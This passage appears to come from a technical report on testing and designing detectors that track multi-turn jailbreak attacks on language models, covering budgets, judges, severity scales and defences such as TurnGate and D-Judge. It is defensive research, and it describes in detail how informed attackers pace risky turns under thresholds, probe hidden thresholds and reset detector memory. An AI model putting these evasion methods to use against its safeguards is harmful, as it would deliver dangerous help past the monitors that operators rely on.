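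3. Write down what the attacker knows at the start (nothing, the design, the exact settings or a running copy) and what they see during the attack (only replies, alarms as well, or the conversation score).
4. Fix how many turns, messages, conversations and accounts the attacker may use, and how much money they may spend.
5. Let the attacker talk to the live model while the detector runs.
6. Apply a stated rule for when the detector's memory resets, and another for the attacker's.
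7. Publish every outcome, including attacks that got through, attacks that failed and runs that broke off for technical reasons.

Ulurmak and Kurban list six things a reader needs to interpret a success rate: what counts as prohibited, what the attacker can access, the attempt budget and stopping rule, how the judge treats partial answers, how much the defence hinders harmless users, and the exact version of the system. These apply to any safety test. If the detector remembers the conversation, the reader also needs to know which settings the attacker knew and the rules for resetting the memory.

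The number of harmless conversations in the test set limits how low a false-positive rate the test can support. If the target is 0.1%, a single conversation determines the threshold in a set of 1,000. With 10,000 conversations, ten false alarms match the target, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The set should also include long conversations and specialist users, because a detector whose memory fades slowly flags them most.

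Tests should separately measure how often a detector flags harmless conversations that resemble attacks. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of more than 1,000 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless one, and reports both a model's risk score and how often it refuses the harmless prompts. A detector could be tested the same way with pairs of whole conversations. But harmless look-alikes are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in a paired set, so a threshold chosen on the pairs could be badly wrong for the service.

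### What the attacker may spend

Money is a useful unit for an attack budget because it puts different kinds of attack on one scale. FAR.AI's announcement *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test that ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, using more than 60 publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber threats. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200.

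The attacker's search method mattered as much as how much they spent. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and 63 of these were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts guided the other 500, of which 385 seem to have worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini, since those counts bring the totals to the published 448 and 249. If so, expert guidance raised the success rate from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini.

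FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". The techniques are public, and the description doesn't mention an attacker who knew a particular detector's settings. Even the $14,200 figure therefore applies only to this search, and a better-informed attacker might pay less. In FAR.AI's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker also says that robustness varies with the domain, the provider and the attacker's access, so a price measured at one level of access may not hold at another.

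### Why replaying recorded conversations is not enough

Replaying transcripts of old attacks through a detector takes less work than attacking it live. Replay is good enough for measuring false alarms, comparing detectors on known attacks and checking that an update hasn't broken anything. But the messages in a transcript are fixed, so the sixth stays the same whatever the detector did at the fifth.

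In the earlier example of a six-turn window, the attacker got risky turns that scored just under the threshold past the detector at turns 1, 7, 13 and 19. Suppose the operator lengthens the window to seven turns and replays that conversation. Turns 1 and 7 now fall in the same window, so the detector raises an alarm at turn 7 and appears to have stopped the attack. A live attacker who knew the new setting would move the risky turns to 1, 8 and 15, so the longer window only reduces the number that fit into a twenty-turn conversation from four to three.

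The recorded replies can also be misleading. If an alarm triggers a warning or switches the model to stricter rules, a live conversation would go differently from that point on.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message in response to the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance and revise them only after a failure. With the same small budget and strict judging, Crescendo and X-Teaming had the highest success rates on all four models. Against GPT-4o, they succeeded 67.3% and 59.8% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the best of the others. The attacks also differ in other ways, so these results only suggest that reacting to each reply helps.

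### When memory resets

Within one trial, the detector's memory should work as it would in service. If opening a new chat clears the memory, the attacker may open one, but each new chat counts towards the limit on conversations. Between trials, testers should wipe everything the detector has stored, including account records, because an alarm in one trial could otherwise make the next one harder for the attacker.

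An attacker that learns from every trial will probably do better in the sixtieth than in the first, so the trials are not independent, which can make the statistics unreliable. Testers can avoid this by letting the attacker learn on practice tasks, then freezing its method and measuring it on new tasks. The attacker can still react to replies and alarms within each task. The published results should include the alarms it set off while practising, because a real attacker might have lost accounts learning the same things.

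### Three runs instead of one

A single success rate against an informed attacker doesn't show how much the attacker gained from knowing the detector, or how much the detector hindered the attacker without raising an alarm. Comparing three runs on the same tasks can separate these effects. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Run | Task completed if alarms are ignored | Task completed before any alarm | Median turns to completion |
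|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 60% | 60% | 8 |
| Detector, static attacks | 60% | 6% | 8 |
| Detector, informed attacker | 42% | 30% | 24 |

To fill in the first column, testers let the detector record its alarms without acting on them and let the conversation continue.

The detector lowers the success rate of static attacks from 60% to 6%, but an informed attacker raises it back to 30%, which removes 24 percentage points of protection. The attacker does this by pacing the attack, which takes three times as many turns. Longer and vaguer conversations also fail more often, so the attacker completes only 42% of tasks even when alarms are ignored. The pacing that the detector forces on the attacker therefore provides 18 of the remaining 30 points of protection, which a test that counted only alarms would miss. The alarms provide the other 12.

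The comparison works only if the attackers have the same skill and budget in every run. Otherwise, the third run might do better because its attacker writes more persuasive messages, which has nothing to do with memory. MT-JailBench offers a way to keep skill constant. Zhang and colleagues divide an attack into five replaceable parts:

- the strategy, or general path of the conversation
- prompt generation, which writes the messages
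- refinement, which rewrites a message that failed
- flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop
- the evaluation function, which judges the replies

Testers could keep the other four parts of the attack fixed and give the detector's settings only to flow control. The difference in the attack's success rate would then measure how much knowing how to pace the conversation helps the attacker.

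Zhang and colleagues tested attacks rather than detectors, and their attacker has no access to safety classifiers. They designed their software to accept added defences, but testers would have to supply the informed attacker themselves. Testers would also need a good prompt generator, because prompt generation explained most of the differences between attacks in the study, and pacing messages well doesn't help if the model refuses them.

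In a fourth run, the attacker sees alarms but doesn't know the detector's settings. This separates the effect of knowing the settings from the effect of persistence, much as Nasr and colleagues' two searches against MELON did.

### Turns to detection and success by budget

The average number of turns to detection can make a better detector look worse. Suppose detector A catches 50 of 100 attacks, all at turn 3. Detector B catches the same 50 at turn 3 and another 40 at turn 12. A averages 3 turns to detection and B averages 7, although B is no slower on any attack. A fairer measure is the share of all attacks caught by each turn, shown next to the share of tasks completed by that turn.

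Ulurmak and Kurban recommend choosing the attempt budgets before the test and reporting the success rate at each one, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a finding by the safety company Gray Swan that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon through prompt injection 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If ten batches of 15 attacks were independent, the rate within 150 attacks would be about 21%.

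Against a detector with memory, an attacker can use a budget of 100 messages for one conversation of 100 turns or twenty conversations of five. The results table should report the number of conversations and the turns in each separately, since an attacker needs more turns to pace an attack and more conversations to restart it.

### What the numbers can prove

Suppose an informed attacker fails in all 60 attempts. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.049, so 60 failures rule out a success rate above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 3% or 4%. After n attempts without a success, the upper limit is about 3/n. It takes 299 such attempts to get the limit below 1%, and about 3,000 to get it below 0.1%.

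Small success rates matter because attackers can try again. If an attack has a 2% chance of success per session, the probability of at least one success in 50 independent sessions is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If the chance is 4.9%, which the 60 failures can't rule out, the probability is 92%.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. A 2% success rate could mean that every task succeeds in 2% of sessions, or that 2% of tasks always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who runs 50 sessions on each task still succeeds at only 2% of tasks. Repeating the same few tasks also adds less information than trying new ones. If testers try 20 tasks 30 times each, and the task alone decides the outcome, their 600 attempts give only as much information as 20. If none succeed, the upper limit on the success rate is then 14%, not 0.5%. Publishing results for each task lets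 readers check how much the outcome depends on the task.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can give the operator mostly false alarms. Peak + Accumulation has a published recall of 90.8% and a published false-positive rate of 1.20%. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million conversations it would catch about 91 of 100 attacks and flag 11,999 harmless conversations. Only about 1 alarm in 133 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. Demonstrating a rate that low requires testing the detector on roughly 33,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

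If attackers learned the settings and recall dropped to 10%, the detector would catch 10 attacks instead of 91, but total alarms would fall by less than 1%. An operator who monitors only the number of alarms would probably not notice, which is a good reason to repeat the test while the detector is in use.

### How far to trust the judge

People can't read every conversation in a large test, so a language model usually judges which attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects the results. They scored each attack first with the kind of judge that came with it, then by counting a success only if three different judges agreed. They also compared the original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges, to a limit of 10 exchanges and no restarts. The table gives success rates against GPT-5, an older model, on 159 harmful requests.

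| Attack | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Foot-In-The-Door drops from second place to last, and Crescendo rises from last to second. A detector test that used only Foot-In-The-Door and its own judge could therefore report a large drop in successful attacks, even though most of the attacks counted as successful had actually failed.

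Requiring three judges to agree biases the measured success rate downward. If each judge independently recognised 90% of real successes, all three would agree on only 73% of them. The rates in the last two columns may be too low, and those in the first two may be too high.

Ulurmak and Kurban describe four known biases in model judges, which may prefer an answer because of its position in a comparison, its length, its formatting, or its resemblance to their own style. Position matters little when the judge reads one conversation at a time, but formatting could matter a lot, because refusals and helpful answers tend to look different. Agreement between several judges is not enough to validate them, since they may share errors.

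Shared errors are especially dangerous if the detector and the judge are the same model. An attack that fools the detector may also fool the judge, so the test would record few successes even if the detector were weak.

The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely the judge is to count at least one failure as a success. A judge that makes this mistake on 2% of failures has a 64% chance of reporting at least one success after 50 independent failures. If the attacker uses the same judge for feedback, the search may favour conversations that exploit the judge's mistakes. Testers should therefore guide the attack with one judge and score it with another, and people should check every claimed success and a random sample of failures.

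### Other signs of a weak test

If an attack's success rate stays flat as its budget grows, the detector may be strong, or the attack may be unable to make use of the extra budget. In the table, Crescendo did no better with 50 exchanges than with 10. But when Zhang and colleagues combined its prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, the new attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. Crescendo's flat result therefore probably reflected the limits of the attack.

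Pacing makes attacks longer, so a detector could score well against paced attacks just by flagging long conversations. Testers can check for this by ranking all conversations by number of turns alone. If that gives an AUROC well above 0.5, they need to add harmless conversations of similar length to the attacks.

An attacker trained against another defence may not have learned how to evade this one. Training against a message-by-message filter teaches a model to lower the score of each turn, but not how to space the turns. Public attacks have a similar limitation. The industry group MLCommons calculates a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's safety results on a standard benchmark and its results under widely known jailbreaks. This is a useful version of the static run, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could do if they knew the detector's settings.

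Testers can check the attacker's competence by first running it against a deliberately weak detector. This detector uses a simple six-turn window, so testers can calculate its undetected budget, and they tell the attacker its settings. If the attacker doesn't get close to the calculated budget, its failure against the real detector is weak evidence that the real detector is robust.

### Safe tasks and publishable failures

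Testing with real weapons questions produces transcripts that nobody should publish, so testers can use proxy tasks for most of the work. They might invent a harmless procedure with eight components, instruct the model never to reveal it, and train or instruct the detector to treat the components as prohibited. The attacker succeeds by recovering all eight before the detector raises an alarm. Testers can check this against an answer key, so they don't need a model judge.

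Proxy tasks work well for testing memory, because decay, windows and weighting handle turn scores the same way whatever the subject. They are less informative about the turn scores themselves. A detector may recognise an invented secret more easily than a disguised question about a toxin, and a model may reveal the secret more readily than dangerous knowledge. A smaller test on real tasks is still necessary, with access limited to people who have a reason to see the material.

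Secrecy makes results hard to check. MLCommons (2026) lists auditable, reproducible attack code among its priorities, so that others can validate and regenerate a benchmark. For a deployed detector, testers can withhold the messages but publish the sequence of turn scores, the turn of each alarm, the task outcome and the money spent. Readers could then recalculate every rate and check whether pacing worked. Scale AI similarly publishes 500 Fortress prompts and keeps a private set that models are less likely to have seen in training.

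Ulurmak and Kurban also want a report on a defence to show attack success alongside the defence's effect on harmless users, its processing time, the judge's reliability and whether the attacker adapted. Leaving out failed attacks would make the attacker seem more efficient, and leaving out successful ones would hide the information the operator needs most.

### Reporting a weakness and rating its severity

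Testers who find a way past a deployed detector should tell the operator privately, send the full transcripts, and agree on a publication date that leaves time for a fix. After the fix, they should repeat the live test with an attacker who knows the new settings, because replaying the old attack could make a small change look like a complete fix.

Gleave says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of frontier models with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Even with FAR.AI's contacts at these developers, he says, companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

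A common severity scale might reduce the first of these disputes. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| What the framework scores | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
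|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Similar capabilities to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run it automatically with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

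The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how low or high that rating can be. The framework compares a jailbreak with the other tools available, so the jailbreak's score can fall as those tools improve. Brown and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure misuse uplift.

The framework adds information that a success rate leaves out. Two detectors might each miss 5% of attacks, but one might let through only help that attackers could easily get elsewhere. The score for ease of deployment is also relevant to pacing. An attack that needs an expert to judge every message would score low, but it would score higher once someone automated the judgement, so a severity rating can change after a test even if the detector stays the same.

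The framework can't replace the test, because it rates jailbreaks that have already succeeded. None of its four scores measures recall, false alarms or the number of turns before detection. It also covers only cyber jailbreaks, as Kumari makes clear in *Explained*, so it doesn't rate a successful attack that seeks help with a biological weapon. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advised against relying on the system in the meantime.

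Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale in July. SecurityBrief UK describes five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, based on capability gain, the breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The two scales use almost the same criteria. The companies whose safeguards the Forum's scale would rate are members of the Forum, so outside testers would have good reason to publish the evidence for each score with the rating.

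## Which design changes make pacing harder, and what do they cost?

An operator whose detector misses paced attacks can change how it discounts or drops older messages, what happens after an alarm, how much an attacker can learn by probing, or what the detector looks for. Most of these changes have some downside for harmless users, and few have been tested against attackers who knew how they worked.

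### Several memories at once

A detector can keep two leaky sums and raise the alarm when either crosses its threshold. For example, a fast sum might keep 80% of its old value each turn and have a threshold of 1, while a slow sum keeps 98% and has a threshold of 2.

The fast sum alone tolerates a steady score of 0.2 a turn, because it loses 20% of a total near 1 every turn. The slow sum loses only 2% of a total near 2, so with both running, the tolerated steady score falls to 0.04. The 100-turn budget falls from 20.8 to 5.96. (The exact limit for the pair is about 5.89, since the fast sum prevents an attacker from opening with a single score near 2.)

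The fast sum still helps because it reacts sooner to bursts. If every turn scores 0.6, the fast sum raises the alarm at the second turn, while the slow sum raises it at the fourth. The fast sum also limits the total more tightly for the first seven turns.

Harmless traffic averaging 0.03 a turn settles at 0.15 in the fast sum and 1.5 in the slow one. Both are below their thresholds, but the slow sum has little margin. If turn scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the slow sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. Late in a long conversation, an average user's slow sum would be above its threshold about 16% of the time. A specialist whose messages average 0.05 would set off the alarm at turn 80 even without any variation.

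A fairer comparison puts each threshold three standard deviations above the harmless level, as before. The table gives the resulting budgets.

| Detector | 5 turns | 20 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, threshold 0.65 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| a = 0.95, threshold 1.56 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| a = 0.98, threshold 3.01 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| a = 0.8 and a = 0.98 together | 1.2 | 3.1 | 8.4 |

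The pair of memories does much better than the single memory with a = 0.95 at 5 turns, about the same at 20, and 10% better at 100. Either memory can trigger a false alarm, so the operator would have to raise both thresholds a little and lose some of the gain. Two memories therefore make the most sense for a service where some conversations last five turns and others last hundreds.

Adding more memories can't push the tolerated rate below the harmless average, because the limit on a single memory still applies to each one. A memory that tolerates 0.02 a turn would eventually flag ordinary users who add 0.03 a turn, regardless of the other memories.

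An attacker who knows about both memories can slow down to 0.04 a turn, or empty both by opening a new conversation. Splitting 100 turns equally into five conversations lets through a total of about 13.5 with the original thresholds, compared with 5.9 in a single conversation. The case for several memories depends on this arithmetic, since no published test seems to have attacked a jailbreak detector built this way.

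### Slower clearing of suspicion

A detector can also forget quickly while a conversation looks ordinary and more slowly once it looks suspicious. Suppose a leaky sum with a threshold of 1 keeps 80% of its total each turn when the total is below 0.5, and 90% when it is 0.5 or higher. It can then lose at most 0.1 in a turn, which is 20% of a total just under 0.5 or 10% of a total just under 1. The 20-turn budget falls from 4.8 to 2.9.

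A plain leaky sum with a = 0.9 has the same budget, but ordinary users' sums would settle at 0.3, compared with 0.15 in the two-speed version. The lower level gives them more room for an occasional odd message.

Slowing the decay above 0.5 even further would cause false alarms. If the sum kept 98% of its value each turn above 0.5, an ordinary user whose total once reached 0.6 would lose about 0.01 a turn and gain 0.03, so the total would keep rising and set off the alarm 30 turns later. At 90%, the same user's total is back below 0.5 after four turns. The slower decay also wouldn't reduce the attacker's budget, since an attacker who knows where it begins can stay just below that level.

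### Alarms that do not reset

THRD's refusal is permanent, the opposite extreme from a warning that clears the score. Ma and colleagues argue that evaluating each later message afresh would only give the attacker a chance to write one that gets through.

Operators have intermediate options. Mishra and colleagues note that production systems often end a session only after repeated violations, so a single false alarm doesn't end it. An operator could instead keep the score after a warning and halve the threshold for the rest of the conversation. For the leaky sum with a = 0.8, that would halve the tolerated steady score to 0.1. The threshold would then be about two standard deviations above the harmless level instead of five, so a user who got one mistaken warning would be much more likely to get another.

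When refusal is permanent, the turn scorer's mistakes do more harm. Ma and colleagues traced most of THRD's wrongful refusals to single words, such as "kill" in "kill the process". A programmer who asks about that command could be refused for the rest of the conversation. In their best scoring prompt, they tell the model to look at the structure of a request instead of its keywords. This prompt produced the lower of the two wrongful-refusal rates given earlier, 12.4%, which is only 2.8 percentage points above the same model's rate without THRD.

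A rule about what happens after an alarm doesn't change how much an attacker who knows the settings can do undetected, because that attacker tries never to trigger one. The rule mainly stops attackers who are still probing or who misjudge a score, and they can start a new conversation unless the alarm stays with the account. The attacks used to test THRD's rule adapted to the model's replies but weren't designed to account for permanent refusal.

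### Secret and varied thresholds

An attacker who can see alarms can quickly find a fixed threshold. Suppose the attacker can also predict scores and knows that the threshold lies between 0 and 2. Each attempt that scores in the middle of the remaining range halves that range, so six attempts narrow it to less than 0.05. About half of the attempts would set off an alarm. The attacker would need more attempts if some predictions were wrong or the model refused some requests.

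The operator could draw a new threshold between 0.8 and 1.2 for each conversation. An attacker who knows the range can stay just under 0.8 and never set off an alarm, while one who aims for 1 gets caught half the time. Against the leaky sum with a = 0.8, the cautious attacker's 20-turn budget falls from 4.8 to 3.84, the same reduction a fixed threshold of 0.8 would achieve.

A varying threshold also flags more harmless conversations than a fixed one with the same average. Suppose the detector flags 2% of harmless conversations at a threshold of 0.8, 0.5% at 1 and 0.1% at 1.2. Picking 0.8 or 1.2 with equal chance for each conversation would flag 1.05%, about twice as many as a fixed threshold of 1. Drawing a new threshold every turn would be worse in long conversations, because each turn is another chance of drawing a low one. If the draws are uniform between 0.8 and 1.2, a total that stays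 at 0.84 has a 10% chance of an alarm each turn and an 88% chance over twenty turns, whether or not the user is an attacker.

Repetition can also reveal the random range. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated attacks on a classifier that randomised its answers. The answers misled an attacker who tried each probe once. A more careful attacker submitted each probe several times, discarded those with inconsistent answers and worked from the rest. Randomisation meant the attack needed more probes, but didn't stop it. In the example above, an attacker who repeats a conversation that reaches 0.9 would set off an alarm in about a quarter of the attempts, and could infer that about a quarter of the thresholds are below 0.9.

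*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) similarly concludes that a detector that answers at random near its decision boundary makes the attacker work harder but performs worse when nobody is attacking. It also describes detectors that use a secret key to choose what they measure. A conversation-aware detector could use such a key to set a different threshold and decay for each account. Probing one account would then reveal less about the others, and the operator could replace the key after a leak. An attacker could still probe the account used for the real attack, or stay below the lowest possible threshold.

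### Asking whether the next answer is enough

TurnGate, from Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, replaces the running total with a different question. It reads the conversation and the model's proposed answer, then predicts whether delivering that answer would give the user enough information to do harm. The right turn to block is

t* = the first turn t at which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

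Here xₜ contains all earlier messages and answers, the current message, and the proposed answer. The harmful goal is g, and Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve it with the information in xₜ. In a harmless conversation, t* never occurs. TurnGate isn't given g, so it has to infer the danger from the text.

An answer from turn 2 counts in full at turn 40, so waiting should not help an attacker. The proposed answer also matters, because the same question may lead to general advice or to the one detail the attacker lacked, and a detector that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish the two.

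To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker pursued 400 harmful goals, 20 times each. It used a tree search, trying several next questions, following the promising ones and backing out of dead ends. A language model marked the first turn with enough information, and another model checked that turn and the one before it. The harmless conversations used the same technical vocabulary for permitted purposes.

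The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pass or block each answer. They first trained it on the marked turns, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at t* and penalise it for blocking too early, missing t* or interrupting harmless users.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Blocked early | Blocked at t* | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
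| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2, user messages only | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

TurnGate's recall is 82.3% if early blocks count as detections, which is reasonable because they also stop the attack. It blocks about one in six harmless conversations. These were deliberately made to resemble harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary traffic is probably lower, but Shen and colleagues don't report that rate. In one of their examples, a user asks three questions about the sociology of drug trafficking. TurnGate allowed all three, while three other detectors each stopped the conversation at a different turn.

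The test covers only about 60 harmful goals, repeated up to 20 times each, so the percentages are less certain than the number of conversations suggests. The results also depend heavily on which subject TurnGate trained on. When it trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% when it trained on cybersecurity. When it trained on cybersecurity and was tested on chemistry, missed attacks rose from 11.8% to 41.2%, and blocked harmless conversations rose from 2.6% to 26.1%. The paper calls the decline moderate, but it is more than moderate for an operator who expects attacks on subjects outside the training data.

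Shen and colleagues also ran TurnGate live against the same kind of automated attacker, which changed its approach after a block but had no description of TurnGate. The attack succeeded 26% of the time with five attempts per goal. With 25 attempts, it succeeded just under 68% of the time, compared with nearly 77% against the best alternative. TurnGate had trained on conversations from this attacker, which made the test easier for it than one with an unfamiliar method.

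An attacker who knows what TurnGate looks for could leave one essential piece out of the conversation and get it elsewhere. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the point of sufficiency depends on what the attacker already knows. Padding might also hide early answers in a long transcript, as it does with guard models. One drawback for harmless users is some delay, because the operator has to hold back each answer until TurnGate has checked it.

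### Disrupting the attacker's feedback

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) interferes with the attacker's search instead of detecting it. Many automated attacks use a judge model to rate how close each reply comes to the harmful goal, and rewrite their messages until the rating rises. D-Judge rewrites the model's replies so that such a judge rates them as more harmful, though their meaning stays the same. The attacker may then build on a useless reply, or stop too soon because the judge has rated a failed attack as a success.

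A small language model rewrites the reply, and a separate program checks that the original and rewritten versions imply each other. If they don't, the system tries again, up to five times.

D-Judge reduced the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 58.3% to 8.6%. The two detectors with conversation memory in the comparison reduced it only to 50.2% and 54.2%. Gong and colleagues judged success from the model's original reply at the point where the attack stopped, so that the rewriting would not distort the results.

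They also gave X-Teaming, the attack that D-Judge had most trouble with, some ways to adapt. The table shows its success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | With D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard X-Teaming | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Judge warned that replies may be rewritten | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| Attack continues after the highest rating | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with a four-point scale | 65.2% | 34.8% |

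Warning the judge made no difference, but continuing after an apparent success nearly doubled the attack's success rate. A stronger judge model also helped the attacker. Each experiment changed only one thing, so an attacker who combined the changes might do better. People who read the replies could be harder to fool, since the meaning stays the same.

D-Judge's rewriting disrupts the search for effective wording more than it disrupts pacing, because an attacker learns a detector's threshold from its alarms, and the rewriting doesn't affect those. Gong and colleagues also expect D-Judge to fail against messages that an attacker has already perfected on another model.

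Every harmless user gets rewritten replies too. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored by a language model, the average fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. The writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25, while the coding score rose slightly. Part of the decline may come from D-Judge also misleading the model that scores the test, and results on a separate instruction-following test were almost unchanged. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in a normal conversation, so a 400-token reply would take about three extra seconds.

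An operator who combines D-Judge with a detector should run the detector on the original replies. Gong and colleagues trained the rewriter to raise Llama Guard's risk scores, so a guard model that reads the rewritten replies may produce more false alarms.

### Rereading every earlier prompt

*The Salami Slicing Threat* (2026) describes a simpler defence called Cumulative Query Auditing. After each new message, it joins all the user's messages into one text and asks a language model whether the combined text is harmful. If it is, the model refuses to answer. Earlier messages never lose weight or drop out of a window, so spacing messages out gives the attacker no direct advantage.

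In a test with GPT-4o as both model and auditor, rereading the prompts reduced the success of all four attacks.

| Attack | Without auditing | With auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Salami, five fixed turns | 87% | 48% |
| Salami, adapting to replies | 91% | 65% |
| Crescendo | 64% | 38% |
| CIA | 54% | 19% |

The paper also contains a proof that auditing stops such attacks before they become harmful. The proof assumes that the harm added at each turn sums to roughly the harm of all the prompts read together, and that the model refuses any text above its harm threshold. In practice, 48% of the basic attacks still succeed, so at least one of these assumptions often fails.

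One likely reason is that the auditor isn't given the model's replies, which contain much of the harmful material in Crescendo, as earlier tests of a gradient-based detector showed. An informed attacker could also add harmless messages to dilute the text, or refer to something in a reply without repeating it. The adaptive Salami attack responds to the model's answers, but nobody tested an attacker who knew about the audit.

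None of 52 harmless prompts led to a refusal. With 95% confidence, this puts the refusal rate below about 5.6%, a bound far too loose for a public service. Processing also grows with the conversation. By the time the user has written 100 messages, the auditor has processed 5,050, counting repeats.

### Training on adaptive attacks

A detector can learn from attacks that change in response to the model, as TurnGate does, but such examples don't guarantee better detection. Before training, Qwen3-4B missed 70.8% of the attacks in Shen's test and blocked 24.7% of the harmless conversations. Ordinary training on individual turns reduced mistaken blocks to 7.0%, but misses rose slightly to 73.8%.

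The improvement came from two changes. Giving more weight to the decisions that matter most reduced misses to 37.9%, and reinforcement learning then reduced them to 17.7%. Mistaken blocks rose again to 16.6% over these two steps, so much of the gain came from the detector blocking more readily.

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trained a separate model on human-labelled conversations to flag hidden intent to the main model. It reports that this reduced the success of common multi-turn attacks by 51.2%, but that result doesn't show whether the defence would work against an attack designed to evade the warning model.

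An attacker can respond to such training with a method the examples don't cover. TurnGate reduced success rates less against a different automated attack, and Shen and colleagues warn that it may have learned habits of the simulated attacker. They recommend training with more varied attackers and with people. To make pacing harder, the attackers used in training would also need to know the current decay, window and thresholds, and adapt again after each round. The final test needs a new attacker, because one that took part in training may no longer find weaknesses.

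The "family-adversarial" training in CRA-Net DA is something else, because it involves no attacker who adapts to the detector.

### Layers and account-level review

If several detectors fail on different attacks, one can catch what another misses. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) proposes four separate checks instead of one combined score. Three examine the user's intent, the context and the consistency of the conversation before the model answers, and the fourth examines the answer. Any check can block on its own, so harmless signals in one can't dilute an alarm in another. But false alarms add up. Four independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless conversations would together flag 3.9%.

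Account-level review can add a slower check that keeps a record after each conversation ends. Suppose reviewers look at an account after three alarms in 20 conversations. If 1% of harmless conversations cause an alarm, independently, only about 0.1% of harmless users reach three. An attacker who causes an alarm in half their conversations almost certainly does. But a specialist whose harmless conversations cause alarms 10% of the time has a 32% chance of being reviewed, so reviewers should look for harm before they restrict the account.

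This layer would help against the attacker in the TurnGate test, who needed up to 25 attempts and triggered blocks along the way. But a perfectly paced attack triggers no alarms, so the account record also has to include conversations that repeatedly come close to the threshold. An attacker could then keep the scores even lower or switch accounts. The TurnGate paper recommends combining TurnGate with the model's own safety training, limits on tools and human oversight in high-risk uses, but it doesn't test that combination.

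The table lists the best-informed attacker that each change has faced in these tests.

| Change | Best-informed attacker tested | Main cost to harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Several memories | None | More false alarms in long conversations |
| Slower clearing of suspicion | None | One odd message counts for longer |
| Alarms that do not reset | Reacted to replies; not designed around the rule | One mistake can end a conversation |
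| Varied thresholds | Knew about the randomness, but attacked a general classifier and not a chat detector | More false alarms than a fixed threshold at the same average |
| TurnGate | Changed course after blocks; did not know the design | Blocked 16.6% of look-alikes; delayed answers |
| D-Judge | Knew that replies might be rewritten | Slower and sometimes worse answers |
| Cumulative Query Auditing | Reacted to replies; did not know about the audit | No refusals in a small test; more processing |
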